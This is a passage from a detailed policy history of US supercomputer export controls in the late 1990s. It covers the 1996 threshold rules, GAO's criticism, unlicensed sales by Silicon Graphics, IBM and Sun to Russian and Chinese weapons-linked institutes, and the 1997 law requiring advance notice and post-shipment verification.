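Of these 192 applications, 24 fell in the range that the new rules opened to civilian buyers in tier 3, and 107, more than half, ran on faster machines. The new limit may have protected fewer applications than this suggests, because the count is based on the computers that American researchers were using, and researchers generally use the fastest machine they can get. Many programs also run on slower computers, with less detail or a longer wait. When the Stanford authors asked about the minimum computing power needed, they found that engineers could design the F-22 fighter without a supercomputer. They conjectured that most military applications were already possible on uncontrollable computers or would be by 2000.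 The count also does not show how important each application was.

The Select Committee estimated the computing needs for nuclear weapons according to the sophistication of the weapon and the amount of test data. In these estimates, "some test data" means one to six tests per class of warhead.

| Test data available | Rudimentary weapon | Intermediate weapon | Advanced or aging weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
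| Full | 200–400 MTOPS (US, Britain, France, Russia, China) | 200–400 (US, Britain, France, Russia) | 400–10,000 (US, Britain, France, Russia, and China if it had US or Russian test codes) |
| Some | 400–1,000 (no country) | 1,000–4,000 (China, India, Pakistan) | 4,000–1,000,000 (China) |
| None | 400–4,000 (North Korea) | 4,000–10,000 (Israel) | More than 1,000,000 (China) |

A country with no nuclear test data needed 4,000 to 10,000 MTOPS for work that a country with full test data could do with a few hundred. The 1996 rules mattered most for countries in the middle of the table. A 4,000-MTOPS computer bought for a university in India or Pakistan would have reached the top of the range for an intermediate weapon. China appears in several places in the table because it had tested some designs and not others. For the hardest task, a full three-dimensional simulation of an untested or aging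 warhead, it would have needed more than 140 times the new civilian limit. Faster computers below that level could still help with two-dimensional models, but the committee said it was unclear exactly how useful computers between 2,000 and 10,000 MTOPS were.

Reinsch drew a different conclusion from similar facts. He told the senators that American engineers had used computers of less than 1,000 MTOPS to build the tanks, aircraft, missiles and ships then in service, and that good test data and experience mattered more than speed. This is a good argument that controls could not prevent a determined country from building weapons, but a weaker one that faster computers would not help, because a country with little test data needs more computing to make up for it.

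### GAO's criticism and the replies

In September 1998 GAO criticized the evidence for the decision but did not say what the thresholds should have been. It found that the Stanford study had not measured the cost of controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS and had set only vague limits for its six factors. For instance, a range of 200 to several thousand units is too wide to show when a particular model can no longer be controlled.

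Reinsch replied that the authors had confidential company sales data that they could not publish, and that the market had since confirmed their forecast. By 1998, he said, manufacturers had sold a few thousand computers rated between 5,000 and 10,000 MTOPS. His staff had found dealers in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering second-hand machines online, many rated above 2,000 MTOPS.

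The sales figures fit the forecast, since they fall within the range where companies expected to lose track of their products. They are weaker evidence on whether a weapons laboratory could get such a computer secretly. The online offers are more direct evidence, but a machine just above 2,000 MTOPS is far slower than the 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS that the study had declared uncontrollable in 1995. The administration had also helped create the market that Reinsch described. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO that US exports of computers and parts had contributed to foreign availability. Still, most of the machines went to allies, who would probably have received them under the old rules too, since the Commerce Department had denied only one license in 1995. Foreign officials also told GAO that they did not enforce American limits on the resale of unlicensed computers. That supports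 Reinsch's view that Washington could not keep track of a machine once it had been sold to an ally without a license.

GAO and the Commerce Department also disagreed about "foreign availability", the legal test of whether buyers can get comparable goods elsewhere in sufficient quantity. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not freely obtain computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. Reinsch conceded that this was probably right under the legal definition, but said that GAO was asking the wrong question. He argued that China needed perhaps four, five or ten machines for much of its weapons work, and could build or buy that many at some expense without an industry that could compete with IBM.

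GAO's other main objection was that nobody had assessed the threat. The government had asked for an examination of how countries of concern could use fast computers for military purposes, but the Stanford study covered only American uses. Goodman told GAO that the government did not systematically collect the necessary data, and the study had recommended that it start doing so. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information about how such computers could help foreign nuclear programs, but the Commerce Department said that officials had not used it for the decision.

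The Defense Department insisted that it had taken the security risks into account in 1995, but Mitchel Wallerstein, who had been its deputy assistant secretary for counterproliferation policy, said that it had made no threat assessment because nobody had asked for one. He had consulted a colleague on the military's Joint Staff, which had concerns but considered the risk reasonable. Harold Johnson, who presented GAO's findings to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, said that his staff had found no study behind the department's claim, and that an official might "consider" something for 30 seconds. However, the National Security Council had refused GAO access to the data and analyses used in the final decision.

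Reinsch acknowledged that the administration had asked what it could control before it asked what was dangerous. He saw little point in reversing the order, arguing that because engineers could design a nuclear weapon on an office PC, a study would find that selling PCs harmed national security, and nobody could do anything about it. His argument is persuasive for PCs, but companies sold far fewer computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. For those, an assessment could have identified the countries and uses where a license requirement was still worthwhile.

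In April 1998, Goodman and Wolcott published a successor study with Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. According to GAO, they noted that the executive branch had still provided little information about which countries could use fast computers for which military purposes. They also discussed a proposal to license each computer according to the highest speed it could reach after upgrades, so that a buyer could no longer import a slow version and add processors later. GAO recommended that the government evaluate this option, along with physical changes to computers bound for tier 3 that would prevent upgrades. The 1998 study became much of the basis for the higher thresholds of 1999.

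## Unlicensed sales to Russian nuclear laboratories and Chinese institutes, 1996 and 1997

In the fourteen months after the January 1996 rules, 23 American computers were sold without licenses to two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and two Chinese institutes. US authorities later imposed penalties over three of the four sales.

### Silicon Graphics and Chelyabinsk-70

Russia designs its nuclear warheads mainly at two laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. In 1996 Chelyabinsk-70 bought four computers from Silicon Graphics under its official name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. Diamond (1997), in *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs*, put their value at $650,000. According to a public statement by Silicon Graphics (1997), the laboratory declared that it would use them to model the atmosphere and water pollution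 from radioactive substances, and to research the safety of nuclear power plants.

The Bureau of Export Administration's (2001) charging letter to Silicon Graphics dates the export to about 22 September 1996. The company used the general license for civilian buyers, then sent memory upgrades under the equivalent license exception about 5 January 1997.

Two of the computers had eight processors and two had four, according to *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* in the Risk Report, which Gary Milhollin's Wisconsin Project published. With more processors, each could reach 4,400 MTOPS. Diamond gives roughly the same figure for all four together. The Risk Report's account is probably better, because its staff had a copy of the company's memorandum to the Commerce Department.

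Officials in Washington had not discovered the sale when Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, told a press conference on 13 January 1997 that his ministry had acquired American supercomputers, four from Silicon Graphics and one from IBM. He said Russia would use them to simulate nuclear explosions now that it could no longer test nuclear weapons.

Two days later Silicon Graphics wrote to the Commerce Department that the sale had not required a license. The company had relied on the laboratory's statement of use and had checked that the laboratory was not on the Denied Parties List, which names people and companies barred from receiving US exports. A vice president, Bill Kelly, told the Risk Report that the company had not known Chelyabinsk-70 was a nuclear site. In February the chief executive, Edward McCracken, conceded "errors in judgment" and said that staff had not asked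 the right questions, but he still believed that all the company's exports to Russia had been legal.

The law did not excuse an exporter for failing to ask who its customer was. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Diamond that checking the list was necessary but not sufficient, and that the company should have called if it was unsure. Kelly's claim is also hard to believe. In 1995 the department had published a directory of Russian defense sites for American exporters, and its entry for Chelyabinsk-70 listed the product line as the development of nuclear weapons. In *Selling US Supercomputers*, Milhollin (1997) pointed out to a House subcommittee that Silicon Graphics also had a sales office in Moscow with Russian staff. Hewlett-Packard had applied for a license to sell similar machines to the laboratory, and the *New York Times* had reported the application.

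But the government had made the mistake easier to make. According to Milhollin, the government's nuclear experts asked the Commerce Department in early 1996 to send computer makers a list of sensitive sites in Russia and China, but the department refused because its policy was not to name such sites in friendly countries. *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*, in Arms Control Today, reports that on 30 June 1997, after the scandal, the department published the names of 13 organizations in China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia that exporters should treat as military-related. It had named only two organizations before that month.

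The criminal case took six years, and in January 2003 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Silicon Graphics had pleaded guilty to two felonies and would pay a criminal fine of $1 million. (The plea describes the machines as "Challenge L" systems, and the charging letter as "Power Challenge" servers.) The company also paid a civil penalty of $182,000, which covered several other matters, including unlicensed processors for Israel's Ministry of Defense. The bureau banned it from exporting to Russia for three years but suspended the ban on condition of good behavior. During those three years, the company needed the bureau's consent for any dealings with military or nuclear users in Russia, including repairs. The settlement did not require it to recover the four computers.

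### IBM's subsidiary and Arzamas-16

IBM's Moscow subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd., began negotiating with Arzamas-16 early in 1995. The laboratory's agent was a Russian company, Jet InfoSystems. In 1996 IBM applied for a license to sell the laboratory one computer, while the subsidiary arranged a separate sale through Ofort, a Russian affiliate of Jet. All the computers were IBM RS/6000s. The following dates come from the Justice Department's account in the USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), and from charges that the Bureau of Export Administration later brought against Jet Info Systems International of Dallas.

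| Date | License application | Sales through Ofort |
|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | IBM applies to the Commerce Department to sell one model 9076-304 | |
| May 1996 | Germany, where the computer would start its journey, refuses permission | The subsidiary begins negotiations with Ofort |
| 24 September 1996 | | IBM's German company sends 16 model 7013-591 computers to the Netherlands |
| 3 October 1996 | | The 16 computers leave the Netherlands for Arzamas-16 |
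| Mid-October 1996 | The Commerce Department tells IBM that it will not grant the license at that time | |
| November 1996 | | An employee of the subsidiary helps install the 16 computers, and Ofort orders one model 9076-308 |
| 27 December 1996 | | The 17th computer leaves Germany for the Netherlands |
| 21 February 1997 | | The 17th computer leaves the Netherlands for Arzamas-16 |

The 16 computers came with two high-speed switches that linked them into a network, and the package cost about $1.5 million. Before the sale, the subsidiary arranged for laboratory staff to see a similar network at work in a Japanese government facility. *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller 1998) reports that the subsidiary told IBM's headquarters the machines were for oil-field research.

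Amanda DeBusk, the assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, told Miller that the subsidiary hid the sales after the US government had turned down its application. The dates do not quite fit her account, because the 16 computers had already left for Russia when the Commerce Department gave its answer. The refusal before the secret sale came from Germany.

The 17th computer left the Netherlands more than five weeks after Mikhailov's press conference. By then, American newspapers and investigators were asking how his ministry had obtained its machines. In January, IBM's Washington office had said it knew nothing about such a sale.

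Mikhailov's own description was also inaccurate or premature. He spoke of a single IBM SP-series computer capable of 10,000 MTOPS, and Diamond reported a price of $7 million. The only SP machine in the court's account is the 17th, which cost about $600,000 and was still in the Netherlands in January. He may have meant the 16 linked computers, or counted a computer he was still expecting. If 10,000 MTOPS was the total for the 16, each would have rated several hundred, far below the 2,000 at which tier 3 controls began.

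The sale would have been illegal even if the computers had a low rating, because the subsidiary admitted that it had reason to believe the laboratory would use them in work on nuclear explosive devices. IBM had built the computers abroad, but they were still subject to US rules because it had used American technology to make them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its announcement of the Jet settlement.

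On 31 July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts. It paid a criminal fine of $8.5 million, the maximum allowed and about four times its revenue from the sales, and a civil penalty of $171,000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) reports that the bureau suspended a two-year export ban and credited the company with full cooperation. Jet's Dallas company later settled for $40,000. Alexander Zisman, who the bureau said had arranged transport for the 17th computer, paid $20,000 and lost his export privileges for five years. Neither admitted the allegations. IBM said it regretted its subsidiary's involvement and had tightened its controls abroad. Prosecutors agreed that the parent company had done nothing wrong.

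IBM had tried to recall the machines, but its reseller refused to cooperate, so IBM ended the relationship. The US government also failed to recover them at first. In October 1997 a State Department spokesman, James Rubin, warned that a Russian refusal to find a solution would jeopardize cooperation and lead to tighter controls, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997). He also said that Russia might keep the computers if it could show that their use was not military. Russia's atomic energy ministry replied that it had bought the equipment through normal channels and had broken no US rules. Russian officials also maintained that American negotiators had promised them access to supercomputers in return for signing the test ban treaty. Rubin denied any such promise.

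By August 1998 Russia had refused to return the 16 computers and said it did not know where the 17th was, according to Arms Control Today's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale*. Vice President Al Gore had approached Russia about the matter without success. The two governments settled the dispute in September 1999, when Energy Secretary Bill Richardson announced that the 16 machines had moved from the weapons laboratory to a civilian "open computing center". By then the laboratory had been able to use them for almost three years. Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*, which reported the agreement, does not mention the 17th computer.

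### What the computers added to Russian weapons work

The Energy Department gave a House subcommittee a low estimate of how much the Silicon Graphics machines had increased computing power at Chelyabinsk-70. To reach it, the department's experts compared the new computers with what the laboratory could have done by taking nearly all its Pentium PCs off people's desks and linking them with the best available software.

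Milhollin disputed this estimate in a written reply. He called the comparison unrealistic because the laboratory had not been working that way, and said other experts in the department had put the increase at 30 to 100 times. He added that the department had a conflict of interest. Silicon Graphics supplied much of the computing for the department's program to maintain American warheads without tests, and officials feared disruption if the company lost its eligibility.

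The department was right to compare the new computers with the laboratory's best alternative. But a room full of office PCs would have had the usual weaknesses of a cluster, so the low estimate was probably too low.

The tenfold increase that Russian officials announced is no more reliable. Milhollin applies it to the Silicon Graphics computers, while Diamond applies it to the IBM system. Mikhailov also had reasons to exaggerate, since he was publicizing a success and said he expected to buy a machine of 100,000 MTOPS within the year.

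John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told Miller that the IBM computers were powerful, but far less so than the best supercomputers, which cost up to $50 million. The prosecutor, Eric Dubelier, answered that any computer was valuable to a Russian laboratory because Russian technology was so far behind. These opinions are compatible, since the machines fell within the range that the Select Committee thought useful for Russia's advanced or aging warheads, and the most likely gain was faster and more detailed work on weapons that Russian scientists already understood. Even that went against the American policy of giving Russia no supercomputers for maintaining its stockpile.

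### The Chinese Academy of Sciences

In the spring of 1996 Silicon Graphics sold a Power Challenge XL with 16 processors to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state body that runs many of China's research institutes. The computer was rated at about 6,000 MTOPS, and a World Bank loan paid for it, according to the Risk Report's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer*. Industry sources told Milhollin that the fastest computers previously sold to China were rated at about 1,500 MTOPS. Silicon Graphics planned to expand the new one to 36 processors and more than 13,000 MTOPS, well above the 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers.

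Silicon Graphics advertised the machine as the most powerful of its type in China. Joseph Dinucci, the company's head of corporate marketing, confirmed on 21 February 1997 that it had sold the machine without a license. He said Silicon Graphics was "very comfortable" with the sale and had not needed a license.

Whether he was right depends on what counted as a military buyer. The Academy had helped develop the flight computer for the DF-5, a missile that can reach American cities, and one of its institutes had studied the effects of underground nuclear tests. Milhollin therefore considered it a missile and military site. But the Academy also did a great deal of ordinary science, and the computer was in its new Computer Network Information Center, which offered time on it to all the major scientific and technological institutes in China. Both weapons designers and chemists could presumably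 have used it from institutes elsewhere in the country.

The Commerce Department's charges against Silicon Graphics do not include the 1996 sale to the Academy. The only Chinese export among them is a computer that the company shipped in October 1998 without the advance notice required by then. The 1996 sale's absence from the charges does not prove that it was legal. Because the Academy was such a varied buyer, the government would have found it hard to show that the company had reason to know of a military use.

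### The Sun computer in Changsha

The fourth case began in Hong Kong. Under the 1996 rules, companies could export computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS to Hong Kong without a license, and they sold machines close to that limit. According to Milhollin, Silicon Graphics sent the Chinese University of Hong Kong an 8,840 MTOPS machine in December 1996 and almost immediately applied to upgrade it to 11,770 MTOPS.

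On 26 December 1996, Automated Systems Ltd., a Hong Kong reseller for Sun Microsystems, sold a Sun computer to a technical institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the Select Committee of the United States House of Representatives, the computer was resold before delivery to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology in Hunan province, where it arrived in March 1997. In its charges, the Bureau of Industry and Security identified the computer as an E5000 server of about 2,700 MTOPS, which Sun exported around 7 February 1997. Sun's shipping agent had declared Hong Kong as the final destination.

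The sale needed a license because the Changsha institute was a military buyer. The institute, also known as the National University of Defense Technology, taught courses on missile and rocket research.

In June 1997 the reseller told Sun that it had believed the buyer was an educational institute "in Wuhan Province" under the Ministry of Education. Wuhan is a city, in a different province from Changsha. Frank Deliberti, a senior enforcement official at the Commerce Department, asked the US embassy in Beijing about the institute and passed what he learned to Sun, which then tried to get the computer back.

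Meanwhile the embassy's commercial officer consulted the Ministry of Foreign Trade and Economic Cooperation (MOFTEC). The ministry first denied that the institute had any connection with the military. It later telephoned to say that the real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation, which reportedly belonged to the commission in charge of Chinese defense technology, and that Sun had known about the corporation's military ties. It added that the statements of end use were fictitious and that the Changsha institute did not exist. The last claim was false, since the Commerce Department's settlement with Sun gives the institute's street address.

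On 14 July the Commerce Department subpoenaed Sun for documents about the sale. According to the charges, a Sun employee then changed "Education Only" to "Electricity City" in a letter on the buyer's intended use, and Sun handed over the altered letter nine days later.

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had raised the matter with China's foreign minister in June. In mid-September the State Department announced that China had asked to return the computer, and praised its "rapid response", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Returns Supercomputer, Adopts New Rules in Advance of Summit* (1997). China still regarded the purchase as legal. According to the Select Committee, MOFTEC's official position was that the government would not help recover the machine and had only helped two private parties clear up a misunderstanding. The committee dates the computer's return to 6 November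 1997, while testimony on the Bureau of Export Administration's website dates it to 9 November. China may have been more accommodating than Russia because President Jiang Zemin was due to visit President Clinton that autumn, and because it had only one server of modest speed to give up.

The penalties came in December 2003. Sun paid $264,000 under its settlement agreement, without admitting or denying the charges. (The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports and Failure to Comply* (2003) gives $269,000.) The $264,000 equals the civil maximum of $11,000 for each of 24 charges, only three of which concerned Changsha. The others covered a sale to the Egyptian army and several breaches of license conditions. Two Sun subsidiaries in Hong Kong paid $11,000 each, and the reseller paid $22,000.

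### How far the 1996 rules were to blame

Milhollin told the House subcommittee that the government had adopted an "honor" system in which an exporter made more money by closing its eyes. The Chelyabinsk sale fits his description well, because Silicon Graphics decided for itself that a nuclear weapons laboratory was a civilian customer. At almost the same time, the government was refusing to let the company's competitors sell to such laboratories. The Changsha sale fits too, because under the old rules Sun would have needed a license to ship the server even to Hong Kong, and officials could have asked who the final buyer was.

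A stricter rule would probably not have prevented the Arzamas sale, because IBM's subsidiary knew that the sale needed a license, had seen Germany refuse one, and lied to its own headquarters. Companies had also broken the older, stricter rules. In August 1992, when the license threshold was far lower, a small Texas firm called New World Transtechnology illegally exported computers to a nuclear equipment factory in China. It was fined $10,000.

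### How officials learned of the sales

Both Russian cases came to light because a minister, Mikhailov, talked about them at a press conference. Milhollin thought that without Mikhailov's boast the government would probably not have known of the Silicon Graphics sales even three months later. The press conference also led to the investigation of IBM. The sale to the Chinese Academy of Sciences became an issue when Milhollin's organization questioned the seller, which had already publicized the sale.

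Accounts conflict on what led to the Changsha discovery. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department told the *New York Times* that it showed "the system works", because the department's safeguards had detected the diversion. The Washington Examiner's *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?* (1997) replied that officials had found the computer only because congressional committees had asked them to look into the matter. Both versions may be partly true. Deliberti's office did identify the buyer, but during a year when Congress was pressing hard for information and the department was reviewing sales by every American producer. The producers had reported exporting 1,437 systems between January 1996 and March 1997, 47 of them to China and 10 to Russia, a list short enough to check buyer by buyer.

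No post-shipment verification exposed any of the four sales. China did not admit inspectors, so the embassy in Beijing had to rely on its contacts and the telephone. Russia allowed visits, but the Commerce Department had no duty to inspect computers sold without a license until Congress imposed one in November 1997. Early that year, the Commerce and Justice Departments planned to send a team to Russia, but to interview people and collect documents for a case that was already public. The only provision for a verification was in the 2003 settlement, in which Sun promised to help the bureau inspect the two servers it had sold to the Egyptian army almost six years earlier.

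Visits might have helped in two of the cases. An inspector who asked to see the Sun server in Hong Kong, or the IBM computers at Ofort, would have found them missing and could have begun tracing them. The computers at Chelyabinsk-70 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were with the buyers named in the paperwork. For Chelyabinsk-70, an official who looked up the buyer's name in the Commerce Department's own directory would have learned enough without a visit.

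## The 1997 law: advance notice of sales and a duty to check every machine

In November 1997 Congress reduced the discretion that the 1996 rules had given computer exporters. Companies now had to notify the government before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and the Commerce Department had to verify every such computer after it arrived.

### The dispute in Congress

Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, and Ron Dellums, its senior Democrat, wrote the proposal as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. The House adopted it in June 1997 by 332 votes to 88. According to Arms Control Today, it would have required the government's written approval before each sale.

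The Senate, by contrast, rejected a proposal from Thad Cochran, a Republican, and Richard Durbin, a Democrat. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* summarizes their amendment as requiring a license for every computer of 2,000 MTOPS or more. Senators instead voted 72 to 17 for a substitute from Rod Grams of Minnesota that kept the existing rules and asked GAO for a study.

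Supporters of a stricter law argued that companies lacked the intelligence needed to recognize a military buyer. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department told senators in June that companies had mostly identified military users, although investigators were then looking into three suspected failures. He said his department had published few names of suspect buyers because a longer list might expose intelligence sources and methods. That was a good reason not to publish the names, but it also supported Spence and Dellums's case, because officials who had to keep the names secret could use them only by reviewing the sales themselves.

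The final law combined a milder form of the House's review with the Senate's GAO study. President Clinton signed it on 18 November, after two veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). Five days earlier, Reinsch had called the new requirements "unrealistic both philosophically and procedurally". He said they would limit the President's conduct of foreign policy, waste the time of the few people available for verification, burden the intelligence agencies and help foreign competitors.

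### What the law required

The computer provisions are sections 1211 to 1215 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, which the U.S. Code reprints with later amendments. Section 1211 let the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency object to a sale. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a license; otherwise, the law authorized the export.

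An objection from a single agency now sent a sale through the ordinary licensing process, even if the exporter considered the sale harmless. That process could still end in approval.

Section 1213 separately required the Commerce Department to carry out a post-shipment verification of each computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to tier 3 from the day the law took effect, whether or not the sale was licensed. Every year the department had to send Congress a list of these exports, with the destination, date, intended user and use, and the result of the check. The law set no deadline for visits, so the department could leave a computer unchecked as long as the report explained in detail why. The first annual report covered 390 computers, and officials had completed checks on only 104.

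The law also required the President to give Congress, within 60 days, a list of all computers above 2,000 MTOPS exported to any country since January 1996, and to identify which buyers in tiers 3 and 4 the government considered military or connected with weapons programs. The Commerce Department had to set up a procedure for exporters to ask about doubtful buyers.

Congress made these rules hard to relax. The President could raise the threshold for notices only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days, which a later amendment cut to 60. The report had to cover the computers' availability from other countries, all their militarily significant uses, and the effect of those uses on American security. Removing a country from tier 3 took 120 days. The law barred the removal of recognized nuclear-weapon states outside NATO (Russia and China) and of countries that had not signed the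 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and whose ratification the test ban treaty needed (India, Pakistan and Israel). The President had no power to raise the threshold for visits until October 1999, when Congress tied it to the threshold for notices.

### One sale, step by step

Suppose in March 1998 an American manufacturer wants to ship a 4,000-MTOPS computer to a university in Moscow for climate research. If the company knows the university does military or weapons work, it has to apply for a license straight away. If it believes the buyer is civilian, it fills in the usual license application form but marks the type of application as "other". The Bureau of Export Administration estimated in its Federal Register rule (1998) that this takes 52.5 minutes.

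The bureau registers the notice only when the form is complete. Within 24 hours it sends copies to the other four agencies, which have nine days to reply. Officials cannot suspend this deadline, so an agency that needs more time has to object. With an ordinary license application, they can suspend the deadline while they question the exporter or wait for an embassy to visit the buyer.

If nobody objects, the bureau's tracking system confirms on the eleventh day that the company may ship. The confirmation does not protect a company that knows of a forbidden use, even if the government failed to spot it. Within 30 days of the export, the company reports the date, the carrier, the waybill number, the model or serial numbers of the goods and a contact at the university. An inspector can later use these details to find the computer.

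If one agency objects, the bureau turns the notice into a license application and can ask for more information. The university may then wait months for its computer or never get it.

The bureau published these rules on 3 February 1998, eleven weeks after the law took effect, so officials also had to verify computers that companies had shipped during those weeks without giving notice.

### The first thirteen months

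Between 3 February 1998 and 19 March 1999 the agencies reviewed 938 notices, as GAO reported in September 1999. More than half concerned China.

| Destination | Notices | Cleared | Met an objection | Incomplete | Later licensed | Later denied | Later returned without action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 503 | 442 | 59 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 47 |
| Israel | 95 | 82 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Russia | 94 | 91 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
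| India | 39 | 18 | 21 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| Saudi Arabia | 22 | 17 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Others | 185 | 178 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 938 | 828 | 101 | 9 | 16 | 6 | 79 |

A few notices named countries outside tier 3, such as Norway and Australia. In some of these cases the computer was to pass through an intermediary in a tier 3 country, and in others it was for a ship that would enter a tier 3 country's waters.

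Russia's weapons laboratories were the main reason for the law, yet only three notices for Russia met an objection. Exporters may have become more careful about sales to Russia. In roughly the same period, they submitted 31 direct license applications for Russia, about one for every three notices, and 37 for China, about one for every fourteen. The comparison is rough because direct applications also covered computers too fast for the notice procedure.

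The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected 59 times, the Defense Department 55, the State Department 14 and the Commerce Department three. The Energy Department, which knew most about nuclear weapons, never objected, but it may still have had concerns, because an agency often stayed silent when another had already objected.

Most objections rested on a suspicion that the buyer was involved in military or weapons work. Of the arms control agency's 59 objections, 39 were to sales to China, and 29 of those concerned telecommunications companies. Its officials said the companies had close ties to the Chinese military, which could use the computers to command its forces. The Defense Department had similar worries about other civilian organizations in China. These concerns had little to do with warhead design, the original reason for controlling fast computers.

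For India, the agencies raised 21 objections, mainly because of sanctions President Clinton imposed in June 1998 after the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests. They had already objected to some sales to Indian research institutes and government bodies, which they feared might pass the computers to missile or nuclear programs.

The State Department also used the procedure for human rights and other foreign policy reasons, objecting to two sales to Chinese public security organizations and one through an intermediary in Serbia. The National Security Council had told the agencies to say in each objection whether the computer might go to a military or weapons-related user. State argued that this instruction did not rule out other grounds for objecting, and Commerce disagreed.

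### How many sales the procedure stopped

Commerce approved 16 licenses and denied only six. The buyers it turned down included Chinese research institutes reportedly doing military work and Indian organizations involved in missile development. For each approved license, the buyer had to accept a safeguard plan and could not transfer the computer without permission, and the exporter had to confirm delivery and installation.

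The other 79 applications are harder to interpret. Commerce returned some because the exporter had not supplied more information within 30 days, typically about the buyer, the people who would have remote access, or the company that would install or service the machine. Other exporters withdrew their applications because the customer had canceled the order or wanted a different computer. Some instead sold the customer a machine below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no license.

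An exporter whose application was returned had to apply again before it could ship the computer. Commerce had no system for tracking these repeat applications and relied on exporters and on its licensing officers' memories. One officer said there had been very few.

Gary Milhollin, who had urged Congress to pass the law, told a House Armed Services Committee hearing in October 1999 that the procedure had stopped 85 machines, counting the six denials and the 79 returns (*U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports*, 1999). Reinsch gave newer figures the same afternoon. Exporters had by then filed more than 2,500 notices, and 205 had drawn objections. Commerce had approved 28 of the resulting applications, denied nine and returned 139.

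Reinsch warned against treating every return as a prevented sale. Companies often filed a notice before they had closed a deal, and the number of computers exported was only a quarter to a third of the number of notices. If the 85 blocked sales were as speculative as the rest, about 20 to 30 would have gone ahead without the law. That estimate is crude but probably closer to the truth than either six or 85.

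Milhollin named several of the buyers. Digital Equipment had tried to sell a $250,000 computer to the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, whose reactors produced plutonium, and a $348,000 computer to the Harbin Institute of Technology, which made parts for Chinese long-range missiles. The government denied both licenses. It also blocked two Silicon Graphics sales, together worth about $500,000, to India's Tata Institute of Fundamental Research and Space Applications Center. Milhollin thought the companies should be grateful for the denials, because they had almost supplied nuclear and missile programs for tiny sums.

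Reinsch said the law forbade him to discuss particular buyers in public and regretted that another witness had not felt bound by it. He believed that in the nine denied cases the exporters would probably have applied for a license anyway because of who the buyers were. That is plausible for a company with "Nuclear Power" in its name, but less so for a telephone company whose military ties were known mainly to the government. The sale to Chelyabinsk-70 had also shown that an exporter could fail to recognize even an obviously sensitive buyer.

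### Buyers who already had American computers

To test the old system, GAO compared the agencies' objections with a list of unlicensed exports from January 1996 to September 1997. In nine cases the agencies had objected to a buyer that had already received a high-performance computer without a license. Four of these buyers were in China, four in India and one in Israel.

The agencies feared that the Chinese buyers, telecommunications companies and universities, would let military users have the computers. The Israeli buyer was a university that might have had links to weapons work. Commerce eventually licensed one of the nine sales and returned the other eight applications.

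Commerce noted that the nine cases were only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO agreed that the proportion was small but considered the cases proof that the procedure could identify suspect buyers. The four Indian cases are weak evidence of this because the agencies objected over sanctions that did not exist when the first computers were sold. In the other five, officials saw a risk in a customer that an exporter had earlier accepted as civilian, but they did not establish that any of these customers had misused a computer.

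An objection could stop only the new sale. The buyer kept the older machine, and because it had arrived before November 1997, the law did not require anyone to inspect it.

### What ten days could miss

A November 1998 Defense Department study, described by the US House Select Committee, found several weaknesses in the procedure. Reviewers assumed that a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it. According to the study, this was probably right in most cases, but the department could not confirm it. A weapons program could therefore improve its chances of getting a computer by ordering through a new or obscure company.

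A foreign buyer could also appoint an American company to submit the notice. That company would handle the paperwork and shipping but would never own the computer. It might know nothing about the computer's real use, so even an honest statement from it could be worthless. The study concluded that ten days were too few to make sure that such companies and their foreign clients were giving accurate and complete information.

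Upgrades were another gap. A buyer could import a computer just below the 7,000 MTOPS license limit and later add processors rated below 2,000 MTOPS each. According to the study, nobody had to give notice of the added processors. The February 1998 rule required notice of parts that an exporter knew would raise an existing computer above 2,000 MTOPS, but a dealer selling ordinary processors might not know what they were for. GAO noted in November 1999 that companies could ship processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS directly to civilian buyers in China and Russia.

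### The exporters' complaints

Dan Hoydysh of Unisys, who represented a coalition of computer companies at the October 1999 hearing, said his members did not want to abolish the procedure. Their main difficulty was that a notice had to name the final user, whom companies selling through distributors often did not know. Some companies had stopped selling in tier 3, and others had removed features to bring a computer below the threshold. Hoydysh also objected to the six-month wait for a higher threshold, which was longer than some products stayed on the market and longer than the 30 days Congress allowed itself to review weapons sales.

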